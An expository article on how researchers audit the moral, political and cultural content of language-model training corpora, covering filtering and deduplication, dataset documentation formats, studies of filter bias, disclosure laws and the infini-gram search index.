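# Tools for auditing moral, political and cultural content in language-model training corpora

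## What a training corpus is and what it means for its content to carry values

A pretraining corpus is the body of text on which developers first train a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Most of the text comes from the web, where people wrote it to sell something, win an argument, preach or pass on a recipe. It is full of judgments about what is right and proper, and auditors try to establish which judgments a corpus contains and how common they are.

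Training corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 4.4 billion documents (a document is one web page, article, book or similar unit) containing 2.3 trillion words, or 3.1 trillion tokens. Reading nonstop at 250 words a minute, one person would need nearly 6,000 years to get through a single trillion of those tokens. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) puts the training data of several well-documented recent models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. Reading a random sample works well enough for content that appears in one document in ten, but it is useless for content that appears in one in a million, which in Dolma would still be more than 4,000 documents.

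### From crawl to corpus

Nearly all open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Its crawler makes each snapshot by fetching pages and following their links. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (discussed below) puts the text of all the crawls before 2023 at 240 trillion tokens. Despite its size, the archive is only a selection of the web, and Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later step can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

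Developers then throw most of it away. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for each step of a typical pipeline. The pipeline first rejects addresses on a 4.6-million-domain blocklist aimed at adult and fraudulent sites. It then extracts the main text of each remaining page, leaving out menus and adverts, and drops pages that a language classifier does not recognise as English. This leaves 48% of the documents. Rules against machine-made spam, odd lengths and excessive repetition reduce this to 23%, and removing duplicates reduces it to a little over 10%.

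Deduplication settings affect how many times a given sentence appears in a training corpus. Exact methods look for identical strings. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl. Fuzzy methods look for documents that are nearly the same. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) break each document into overlapping five-word sequences, compute 112 numerical fingerprints from them, and sort the fingerprints into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints match in any one group. If *s* is the share of five-word sequences that two documents have in common, the chance of catching the pair is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. The chance is about 77% when they share three quarters of their sequences and about 5% when they share half, so this method usually removes lightly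 edited reprints but keeps heavily edited ones.

The FineWeb team also found that removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots did little to improve the models they trained. It removed up to 90% of the data in the oldest snapshots, and in the 2013 snapshot they examined, the text it kept had more adverts and keyword lists than the text it removed. They chose to deduplicate each snapshot separately, which produced better models. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times, which gives long-lived sites extra weight.

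Filters can carry values of their own. C4, an English corpus made from a single web snapshot from April 2019, excludes every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that only 31% of a sample of the excluded documents fell into largely sexual clusters; others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The list removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain. Soldaini and colleagues go further and call the selection criteria of "quality" filters in general "inherently ideological".

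Developers still filter their corpora, now often with trained classifiers. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, lists a classifier for "sensitive content". Some evidence favors filtering less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models above a modest size did better when trained on unfiltered text than on text from any of five filters, provided they trained for long enough. The experiments used pools of at most 10 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of a commercial corpus. If the result held at full scale, developers would have a reason to keep much of what they now remove.

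### Open corpora and closed ones

Seven open corpora recur in the literature on auditing.

- C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, has 156 billion tokens and served to train Google's T5 model.
- The Pile combines 22 sources into 825 GiB of mostly English text, as *The Pile* (2021) describes.
- RefinedWeb is English text from the web alone, five trillion tokens of it, of which 600 billion are public.
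- *CulturaX* (2023) covers 167 languages in 6.3 trillion tokens.
- Dolma mixes English web pages with code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, out-of-copyright books and Wikipedia; *Olmo 3* (2025) introduces a successor, Dolma 3.
- FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens of English web text.
- Common Corpus has about two trillion tokens in many languages, all openly licensed or out of copyright, and much of it dates from the nineteenth century or earlier.

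These sizes are only roughly comparable because each team splits text into tokens differently. For C4, *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports 154 billion tokens, while Soldaini and colleagues report 175 billion.

The companies behind the leading commercial models do not release their training corpora. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that training data was among the subjects they revealed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, though the criteria and the list of companies also changed. The European Union's AI Act now requires companies to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL, a Dublin research group, reviewed these summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and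 found none that named the specific websites a company had crawled.

So most audits study open corpora as stand-ins for closed ones. Soldaini and colleagues designed Dolma partly for this purpose, choosing sources that resembled what was known of other developers' training data. The resemblance is limited, though, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, notes that outsiders do not know how those crawlers choose pages. Companies also add licensed and machine-written text. A finding about C4 is therefore at best a reasonable guess about the corpus of a closed model.

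### Four things an audit may measure

Value-laden content is text that expresses or presupposes a judgment about what is good, right, just or proper, or that presents one group's norms as normal. Three invented documents that mention obedience to parents show how different such texts can be. On a cookery page, the writer recalls, "My mother said never to lift the lid, and like any good daughter I obeyed." A sermon tells children to obey their parents because it is right. A news report covers a minister who wants schools to teach children to obey their parents, and a teachers' union that calls the plan backward.

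An audit can measure whether a document mentions a topic, and the three documents are alike on that measure. It can also measure stance, the position a text takes for or against something, and only the sermon argues for a position of its own. An audit can identify who holds each stance, which matters for the news report because its two opposed stances both belong to people it quotes. It can also look for what a text presupposes. The cookery page doesn't argue for anything, but its phrase "like any good daughter" assumes a norm about how daughters should behave.

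Mentions, stance, speaker and presupposition are not equally hard to measure. An index of exact words can count mentions in trillions of tokens. Identifying stance takes a human reader or an automatic classifier. To identify the speaker, an auditor has to separate quotation from assertion and then find out who wrote the document. Dodge and colleagues point out that web text often doesn't include this information. Presupposition is probably the hardest to detect, since a writer who takes a norm for granted has no need to mention it. A low count of texts arguing for obedience could therefore mean that the writers did not believe in it, or that they took it for granted.

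### Prevalence and influence

Prevalence is the share of documents in a corpus that truly have a given property. Influence is how much those documents change the trained model, and prevalence is a poor guide to it.

Documents are an uneven unit of measurement because their lengths vary widely. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in The Pile is an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, while 7,533 others are empty. Developers also train models on some sources more often than others. The Pile's web portion makes up 27.5% of its raw text but only 18% of the text used in one full training pass, because other sources are repeated two or more times. Accidental duplicates have a similar effect. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, another open corpus, are duplicates. Earlier research cited in the RefinedWeb paper suggests that even a few repeats can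 have an outsized effect in very large models.

Models are also trained on text after pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in its final training stages. The final stages used less than 1% as much text, but developers choose that text to change how the model responds.

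Dodge and colleagues compared bias in a model with sentiment in its training corpus. They put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4. Each question made the model choose between two ethnicities, for instance by saying which of two women was a bad driver. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the model favoured most, and "Arab" among those it favoured least. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% for "Arab". The model's bias matches this difference, but UnifiedQA had further training on other data, and nobody trained a second model on an altered C4 to see whether the bias would go away. Dodge and colleagues state that they have not shown a causal link.

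### Precision, recall and agreement

Auditors who label documents need to know how far to trust the labels. Suppose a careful reader finds that 100 of 1,000 documents endorse obedience to parents, a prevalence of 10%. A classifier labels 120 of the 1,000 as endorsing it, and 80 of those labels are correct. Its precision, the share of its positive labels that are correct, is 80/120, or 67%. Its recall, the share of the true cases it finds, is 80/100, or 80%.

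Precision depends heavily on how rare the content is, and most of the value-laden content that people worry about is rare. If only 10 documents in 1,000 endorsed obedience and the classifier made errors at the same rates, it would find 8 of them and wrongly mark about 44 others. Precision would drop to 15%, and an auditor who counted the marked documents would report about five times the true prevalence.

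The careful reader's verdict is itself a judgment, so auditors usually have two or more people label the same documents and check whether they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when most documents are plainly negative. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person says yes. If a second reader replaces the classifier and makes the same 120 marks, the two readers agree on 80 positives and 860 negatives, so *p*ₒ is 0.94. By chance they would both say yes in 0.10 × 0.12 of cases and both say no in 0.90 × 0.88, so *p*ₑ is 0.804. Kappa is then 0.69, which is much less impressive than 94% agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When kappa is low, a classifier's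 precision means little, because the people who supplied the correct answers disagreed about them.

### Two schemes for sorting values

Moral foundations theory is the scheme auditors most often use for moral content. It comes from psychology, where Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004. It sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. The sermon on obeying parents falls under authority.

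The main objection is that the five categories may not fit everyone's morality or language. In *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) regard the theory as well supported across cultures. But they also report that the five-part model fitted poorly in a Swedish study, though better than its rivals, and that the standard questionnaire has problems outside English. This evidence comes from questionnaires, so it doesn't directly show how well the categories work on text. They warn that word lists often miss moral judgments that depend on context. A list with "obey" under authority would score the cookery page and the sermon alike.

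Political content is usually measured on a left-right scale, and the objection is that this scale is specific to a particular country and period. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), for example, uses language models to label documents as left, neutral or right. Its instructions tie "right" to Republican and conservative viewpoints and give "estate tax" and "pro-choice" as left-leaning terms. These instructions are reasonable for recent American news, but they also list "traditional values" as a mark of the right, so a sermon defending such values would probably be labeled right-leaning even if the preacher was a Welsh socialist in 1890.

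## Written documentation: what datasheets record and leave out

An auditor can start with what the makers of a corpus wrote about it. Documentation is quick to read, and it sometimes holds facts that nobody could recover from the text, such as why the makers chose one source over another. Two formats, datasheets and data statements, have shaped this documentation. Researchers proposed both in 2018 and tested them on small datasets of face photographs, film reviews and about 19,000 tweets. The makers of a corpus with billions of documents often can't answer the same questions.

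### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components supply each part with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every machine-learning dataset should come with one too. The 2020 revision has 53 questions under seven headings. None is directly about what the texts in a dataset approve or condemn, but the answers to several could reveal this indirectly.

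| Heading | Questions that bear on values | What a full answer could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | Who made the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid? | Interests behind the selection |
| Composition | Is it a representative sample? Does it contain offensive material, identify subpopulations, or reveal religious beliefs or political opinions? | Which groups and views are present |
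| Collection process | How did the makers sample the material, and when did people create it? | The period, and the rule of selection |
| Preprocessing | What cleaning did the makers do, and did they keep the raw data? | What a filter took out |
| Uses | Could the composition lead to stereotyping or unfair treatment? | Skews the makers already know of |
| Distribution | None (licences and access) | Nothing about values |
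| Maintenance | Is there an erratum, and can outsiders contribute? | Later findings about the content |

The question about religious beliefs and political opinions is about privacy, although it looks the most promising for an audit of moral and political content. It lists them with health records, bank details and criminal histories, and Gebru and colleagues explain that such questions help to show whether a dataset complies with data-protection law. A political party's membership list would call for a "yes", but a thousand anonymous sermons might not, even though they contain far more moral argument.

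The question about offensive material has a similar gap. It covers text that might insult, threaten or upset a reader. A courteous Victorian essay against votes for women might do none of these things, but an auditor would still want to know about its position.

Gebru and colleagues do not intend a datasheet to serve as proof of what a dataset contains. They want people to write datasheets by hand, partly to make them think about what they are collecting. They note that finding unwanted bias often requires demographic information, which the makers of a dataset scraped from the web cannot get. Gebru and colleagues moved questions about law and ethics to other headings after finding that product teams at technology companies tended to skip these questions when they had their own heading.

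### Data statements

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) designed a format specifically for language data, centred on whose language a dataset contains. They ask for the language and dialect, and for the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the "speakers", meaning whoever produced the text, in speech or writing. They ask for the same details about the people who labelled it. Other fields cover the time and place, the intended audience, the genre and topic, and the reasons for choosing these texts.

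They cite two surveys of conference papers, from 2009 and 2015, in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language studied. The unnamed language always appeared to be English. Researchers treated English as the normal case and saw no need to mention it, much as the writer of the cookery page took for granted how a good daughter behaves.

One worked example of a data statement describes about 19,000 tweets that two researchers collected to study hate speech. The search terms came partly from members of feminist Facebook groups and partly from the researchers' own intuition, and the researchers chose their expert labellers for their attitudes to intersectional feminism. The data statement thus tells readers that a particular political outlook influenced both which tweets entered the dataset and who judged them. That outlook may have suited the task, but without the data statement,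 someone who downloaded the labels could not have known about it.

Bender and Friedman concede that precise information about speakers may not exist for text from the web. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) set out a third version of the format, which partly addresses this problem, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. They recommend drawing on studies of the wider population, such as surveys of Wikipedia's editors, and advise against guessing people's gender from their names. The documentation should state what is unknown. They also invite details of the cultural context and ask dataset makers who select from a larger collection to list the filters they used and the reason for each. That last request may be the most useful one in either format for an audit of values.

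In 2018, Bender and Friedman wanted the data statement of every source dataset in an appendix. In the new version, McMillan-Major and Bender ask only for the immediate source. If one team filters the web, a second filters the result and a third builds a corpus from that, the third only needs to refer to the second team's dataset. The first team's reasons for filtering as it did, which may have mattered most, can be missing from the final corpus's documentation.

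### What the makers of large corpora wrote

In *Datasheet for the Pile*, published a year after The Pile came out, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answer many of the questions source by source. They have "no idea" how representative any of the sources is. Asked whether the sources contain offensive material, they answer "probably" for all except the computer code and the mathematics problems. They expect that the corpus reveals religious beliefs or political opinions, but do not know to what extent. They could have answered yes, because one source is the proceedings of the European Parliament, in which named politicians state their political opinions.

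Biderman and colleagues answered the question about subpopulations more fully. They confirmed that some texts in eight sources, including court opinions and books published before 1919, deal with race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. For eleven others, including the European Parliament, they did not know. The confirmations cover only topics. The datasheet records that the old books in The Pile discuss race, and describes them as "high-quality, classic literature", but it does not record the views their authors held.

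Biderman and colleagues give exact dates for some sources but no starting date for others, including the general web pages, the film subtitles and nearly all the modern books. The sources without a starting date make up about half of the raw text. The parliamentary transcripts came with tags giving each speaker's name and language, but the dataset's makers kept only the name, although the language would also have been useful.

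One answer does describe a value judgment, though it isn't labeled as one. For one of the web sources, the makers kept pages that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit if the links had a combined score of at least 3 from users' votes. Reddit users thus decided what counted as worth reading. Demographic surveys of those users would have helped readers judge the likely slant, and McMillan-Major and Bender recommend this kind of evidence.

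Soldaini and colleagues wrote a more informative datasheet for Dolma. They state that the dataset is not a representative sample of any of its sources and may over- or under-represent some online communities. The scientific papers lean towards science and engineering, the books mostly date from before 1927, and the Wikipedia text may favour people and events from the global north. They made no attempt to change the balance of social groups. They were answering a question about whether the dataset unfairly favours or harms a particular group, under a heading for legal and ethical considerations. Gebru and colleagues had dropped that kind of heading because product teams avoided it, but the research institute behind Dolma, which had an ethics committee and nothing to sell, was apparently willing to answer.

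Soldaini and colleagues also object to the data statement's requirement to describe who wrote the texts. They point out that many people post anonymously on purpose, so trying to work out who wrote a text can be "ethically fraught". Estimates for a whole population of writers avoid this problem, but an auditor can't use them to tell which writers hold which views.

Other makers answer datasheet questions from general knowledge. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes another web corpus, answers the question about sensitive data by noting that people often debate politics and religion online, so the corpus very probably contains such material. This is surely true, but anyone could have written it without opening the corpus, and it would be equally true of a corpus with the opposite political slant.

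Common Corpus has better records. Most of its documents carry a source address and a licence, and Langlais and colleagues also give the year of creation for the historical books and periodicals. An auditor can therefore separate texts of the 1850s from those of the 1920s, which is impossible for much of The Pile. A reprint may still be listed under the year it was reprinted rather than the year the text was written. The historical material covers more than 13 languages, but all of it comes from institutions in the United States or the European Union, so it includes text from a colonised country only if one of those institutions held it.

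Langlais and colleagues call this "ethical data" in the paper's subtitle, referring to copyright, privacy and openness. They praise the historical collection for its variety of style and its usefulness for creative writing. They ran a toxicity filter over the public-domain text, so they knew that some of it was objectionable. Yet their description of the collection covers languages, institutions and rights, but not what its eighteenth- and nineteenth-century authors thought about women, religion or empire.

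### Documentation written by outsiders

Some of the most useful documentation has come from people who had no part in making the corpus. An early example is the datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books by unpublished authors from the self-publishing site Smashwords. Google used the collection to train BERT, an influential language model released in 2018. BookCorpus's makers had documented little about it, so Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote the missing datasheet in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*. They found that only 7,185 of its 11,038 books were distinct and that romance novels were heavily over-represented. They also found signs of a skew in which religions the books represent, but left measuring it to later researchers.

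These findings matter for an audit because the label "books" suggests a broad sample of published literature. A collection full of repeated romance novels reflects particular norms about love, marriage and how men and women should behave. Biderman and colleagues cite the study in their datasheet for The Pile, which contains a larger collection from the same site, but do not report its findings.

Dodge and colleagues did similar work on C4 in the same year. They found that the largest single source in the corpus, which was meant to represent the web, was Google's patent site. Just over half of the pages they checked were hosted in the United States. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Server location is a rough guide to where writers live, since many Indian sites use American hosts, but that probably doesn't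 explain a gap this large.

Besides documents in African American English, the word blocklist removed 32% of the documents that the dialect model classed as Hispanic-aligned English, about five times the rate for White-aligned English. Among mentions of identity groups, those of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. The list's makers had included sexual words to filter out pornography, but this also removed pages on which gay people wrote about their lives.

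### What filters remove

A filter also changes what later audits find. Elazar and colleagues looked for toxic language in C4 with a word list and a trained classifier. The word list flagged only 0.01% of documents, the lowest figure for any corpus they studied, while the classifier flagged 5.75%. C4's filter had already deleted pages using a similar word list, so it had removed many of the pages that the audit's list would have flagged.

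The higher figure, 5.75%, could be well above the true prevalence because Elazar and colleagues counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence in it. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in 500, and a typical document had 30 sentences, it would flag nearly 6% of harmless documents. The two figures alone are not enough to determine the true prevalence.

These audits are now several years old. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on more recent text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They used a program to find people's names in each sample and match them to entries in Wikidata, a public database, which supplied gender and origin. This gave about 128,000 mentions of people per sample, two thirds of which referred to Western men.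 They then ran each filter and counted the mentions it removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
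| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters target harmful text, and under each one a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions. With Perspective the difference is too small to mean much, but the classifier used for Dolma removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men. Pornography partly explains this, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor. Developers may well want to remove that text, but women were already a small minority of the people mentioned, and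 the filters reduced their share slightly further.

The harm filters also use different definitions of harm. The C4 list mostly caught sexual words. The most common matches for the HateBase list, which comes from hate speech research, included "slave", "blacks" and "married to", so that list would remove a lot of ordinary writing about the history of slavery. Among the classifiers, profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. A developer who picks one of these tools is also choosing whether to focus on sex, insults or racism, perhaps without realizing it.

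The last two filters in the table select for quality. They keep documents that resemble an example of good writing, either Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users had voted for. They remove far more text than the harm filters do, but the text that remains is no cleaner. The Reddit-based filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common. Both filters measure quality by resemblance to the chosen source, which includes whatever Wikipedia's editors or Reddit's voters favour.

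The study counts only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, which contains more men than women and more Westerners than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train a model on the filtered text, so they can't tell whether removing 1% of the mentions of a group changes a model's behaviour. They also did not look at opinions, so their results don't show whether a filter removes more conservative text than progressive text, or more sermons than news reports.

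Each of these filters involves a judgment about which text deserves to stay, but a reader of the finished corpus can't tell a deleted page from one that was never written. To measure what a filter did, an auditor needs the text from before the filter ran, or at least the code and the original source. C4 is unusually open to study because it exists in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Soldaini and colleagues published the code for Dolma but do not offer the raw data for download outside their institute. An outsider with enough computing power could rerun the code on Common Crawl.

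When documentation is thin, even specialists can disagree about whether a corpus was filtered. Stranisci and Hardmeier write that The Pile was filtered with profanity-check to remove toxic content. Elazar and colleagues, whose study included The Pile, write that C4 was the only corpus they studied that had been explicitly filtered for toxicity. The Pile's datasheet doesn't settle the disagreement, because under preprocessing Biderman and colleagues only refer readers to the paper on the corpus.

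Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their training corpora, and describe documentation of filters as fairly open around 2021 and declining since. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a method for filtering harmful text. Other developers still used the standard templates but filled them with generalities. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" but does not define "harmful". Stranisci and Hardmeier single out Dolma as an exception because its developers checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English.

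### What the law requires

Two laws now require developers to publish some documentation. One, the European Union's AI Act, requires summaries of training data, and the European Commission issued a template for them in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

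The template has three parts. The first covers general facts such as the languages and the approximate amount of text. The second covers sources by type: public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, users' data and machine-written text. In the third, companies describe how they respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content. The most useful item for an audit of values is in the second part, where companies that crawl the web must list the top 10% of domains they took text from, measured by amount of content. Researchers already know a good deal about the politics of newspapers and the beliefs of religious sites, so they could estimate a slant from such a list. But none of the summaries AIAL reviewed included one.

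California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the period of collection, and any personal information or copyrighted material. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose, which comes close to what McMillan-Major and Bender ask for. A detailed answer would have to explain the developer's filters, but because the law asks only for a high-level summary, a developer might say only that it filtered the data "to improve quality and safety".

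Neither law requires companies to report the viewpoints in their data or which groups' text a filter removed. Both mainly cover rights in the data, especially copyright and privacy. The European template covers the removal of illegal content, but it has no field for reporting lawful text that a company deleted because it disliked the opinions in it.

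## Searching trillions of tokens for exact words

Documentation rarely covers the opinions in a corpus, so an auditor has to look at the text itself. The simplest way is to pick a phrase and count how often it occurs. Without an index, a program has to read the whole corpus for each phrase. Even at a gigabyte a second, that would take about an hour and a half for RedPajama, which Elazar and colleagues measured at 5.6 terabytes. Building an index is slow, but it happens only once, and each search then takes seconds or less.

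For a long time the usual index was a table of n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens), each with its count. These tables grow so quickly with *n* that researchers mostly stopped at five tokens and kept only the frequent sequences. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) reports that a table of five-token sequences for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. Even that table wouldn't include a count for "Honour thy father and thy mother", which is six words long.

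### How infini-gram works

Liu and colleagues built infini-gram to handle phrases of any length. It is an exact-match index, which counts and locates every occurrence of a given string. It consists mainly of two long lists, the token array and the suffix array. The token array is the corpus itself, with each token replaced by a number below 65,536 so that it fits in two bytes. The suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

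The table shows the suffix array for a toy corpus of 14 tokens, counting the full stops: "thou shalt not kill . he did not kill . thou shalt not steal". Each row gives a position in the corpus and the text that starts there. The last column gives the token just before that position, which Infini-gram doesn't use but a later version of the index does.

| Row | Position | Text from there on | Token before |
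| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | . he did not … | kill |
| 2 | 10 | . thou shalt not … | kill |
| 3 | 7 | did not kill … | he |
| 4 | 6 | he did not … | . |
| 5 | 4 | kill . he … | not |
| 6 | 9 | kill . thou … | not |
| 7 | 3 | not kill . he … | shalt |
| 8 | 8 | not kill . thou … | did |
| 9 | 13 | not steal | shalt |
| 10 | 2 | shalt not kill … | thou |
| 11 | 12 | shalt not steal | thou |
| 12 | 14 | steal | not |
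| 13 | 1 | thou shalt not kill … | (start) |
| 14 | 11 | thou shalt not steal | . |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. For "not kill", it starts in the middle, at row 7. That row matches, so the first match is either there or higher up. Row 4 ("he did not") and row 6 ("kill . thou") both come too early in the alphabet, so row 7 is the first match. A similar search finds the last match at row 8, and the count is 8 − 7 + 1 = 2. Each check halves the number of rows left to search, so a list of a trillion rows needs only about 40 checks for each end. The real index sorts by the tokens' numbers instead of the alphabet, which works equally well because any fixed order puts identical phrases side by side.

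The count of 2 for "not kill" is correct, but one match is a commandment and the other reports that somebody did not commit a crime. An auditor who treated the phrase as a sign of moral prohibition would be wrong about the report. The longer query "shalt not kill" matches just the commandment, but only because the commandment uses the unusual verb "shalt".

The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. Five bytes can point to about a trillion byte positions, or half a trillion two-byte tokens, so Liu and colleagues split larger corpora into pieces and add up the counts. Their index of RedPajama takes about 10 terabytes, and one machine with 128 processors built it in two days. They also indexed Dolma, The Pile and C4, bringing the total to 5 trillion tokens. The index stays on disk, and counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds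 on average, even if the phrase is 1,000 tokens long.

The same lists show where each match is and what follows it, so an auditor can open the documents and read them or look up how a phrase continues. In the toy corpus, "shalt not" continues with "kill" once and with "steal" once. In the real index, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times and is always followed by "Approach", because the phrase is the start of a textbook's title. An auditor could look up what follows "a good wife" in the same way, without guessing the answers first. Liu and colleagues also used these continuations as a simple language model. To predict each token, they found the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in The Pile and checked what followed it there. This method correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in human-written documents.

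### The public interface

Anyone can query infini-gram over the internet. In June 2026 its documentation page, infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, listed six full corpora.

| Corpus | Documents | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 3.08 billion | 4.58 trillion |
| DCLM-baseline | 2.95 billion | 4.34 trillion |
| Dolma 1.7 | 3.40 billion | 2.60 trillion |
| RedPajama | 931 million | 1.39 trillion |
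| The Pile | 211 million | 383 billion |
| C4 | 365 million | 198 billion |

It also listed the training data of three chat models from the OLMo family, about 4.6 trillion tokens each, and a few small samples. RefinedWeb, FineWeb, CulturaX and Common Corpus were missing. To search those, an auditor has to build an index with the software Liu and colleagues published. The absence of Common Corpus matters most for historical work, because that corpus contains many old books and periodicals.

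In the page's worked example, "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, and the engine took less than a millisecond to count the occurrences. Raw counts from corpora of different sizes are not comparable, so it is better to divide by the number of tokens, which here gives 1.7 occurrences per million tokens.

The interface can mislead an auditor because it matches whole tokens, and most tokens at the start of a word include the space before it. A search for "obey" would therefore miss the word where it directly follows an opening quotation mark, as it may in a quoted command. It would also miss the capitalized "Obey".

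A more serious problem is that searches combining two terms can miss every match. By default, the interface only counts matches where the terms are within 100 tokens of each other. If a term has more than 50,000 matches, the interface examines a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it and estimates the total from those. According to the documentation, a search for "birds AND oil" can return zero for this reason. Suppose one term appears in 50 million documents, and 500 of those also contain the other term nearby. The sample covers one document in a thousand, so more often than not it will contain none of the 500. The interface marks such counts as approximate, and an auditor shouldn't treat an approximate zero as evidence that the terms never appear near each other.

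### A smaller index

A research group can manage ten terabytes, but the raw web is far bigger than RedPajama. The Allen School (2026), the University of Washington's computer science school, estimates that storing an internet-sized index would cost around $500,000 a month with earlier methods. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cuts the index to 44% of the size of the text it covers by using the FM-index, a data structure from 2000 that is common in genetics.

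The FM-index relies on the last column of the table above, which gives the token before each row's first word. To count "not kill", the program works backwards from "kill". Rows 5 and 6 begin with "kill", and both have "not" in the last column, so "not kill" occurs twice. The occurrences of a word in the last column are always in the same order as the rows that begin with that word. These are the first two occurrences of "not" in the last column, so they correspond to the first two rows that begin with "not", which are rows 7 and 8. In the last column, those rows contain one "shalt" and one "did", so "shalt not kill" occurs once.

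A program can rebuild the entire text from this column by stepping backwards, so the index doesn't need a separate copy of the corpus. The index stores the column compressed, with shorter codes for common characters. It also keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others as needed.

The new index seems to be about a fifth the size of the original infini-gram's, not 7% as the Allen School reports. Xu and colleagues explain that the 7% is relative to a standard suffix array, which they put at six times the size of the text. The original infini-gram saves space by working on tokens. At seven bytes per token, its index of The Pile should take up about 2.7 terabytes. The new one takes up 0.59 terabytes, according to *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a dissertation by infini-gram's lead developer.

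Infini-gram mini is slower than the original infini-gram, which counts a phrase of any length in The Pile in about 14 milliseconds. Infini-gram mini takes a step for every character and reads from the disk each time. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a search for 100 characters, roughly a long sentence, took 0.7 seconds in The Pile and 2.9 seconds in DCLM-baseline. A search for 1,000 characters in DCLM-baseline took 25 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a single phrase, but searching DCLM-baseline for a list of 10,000 short words would take over an hour, compared with a few minutes at the original's speed.

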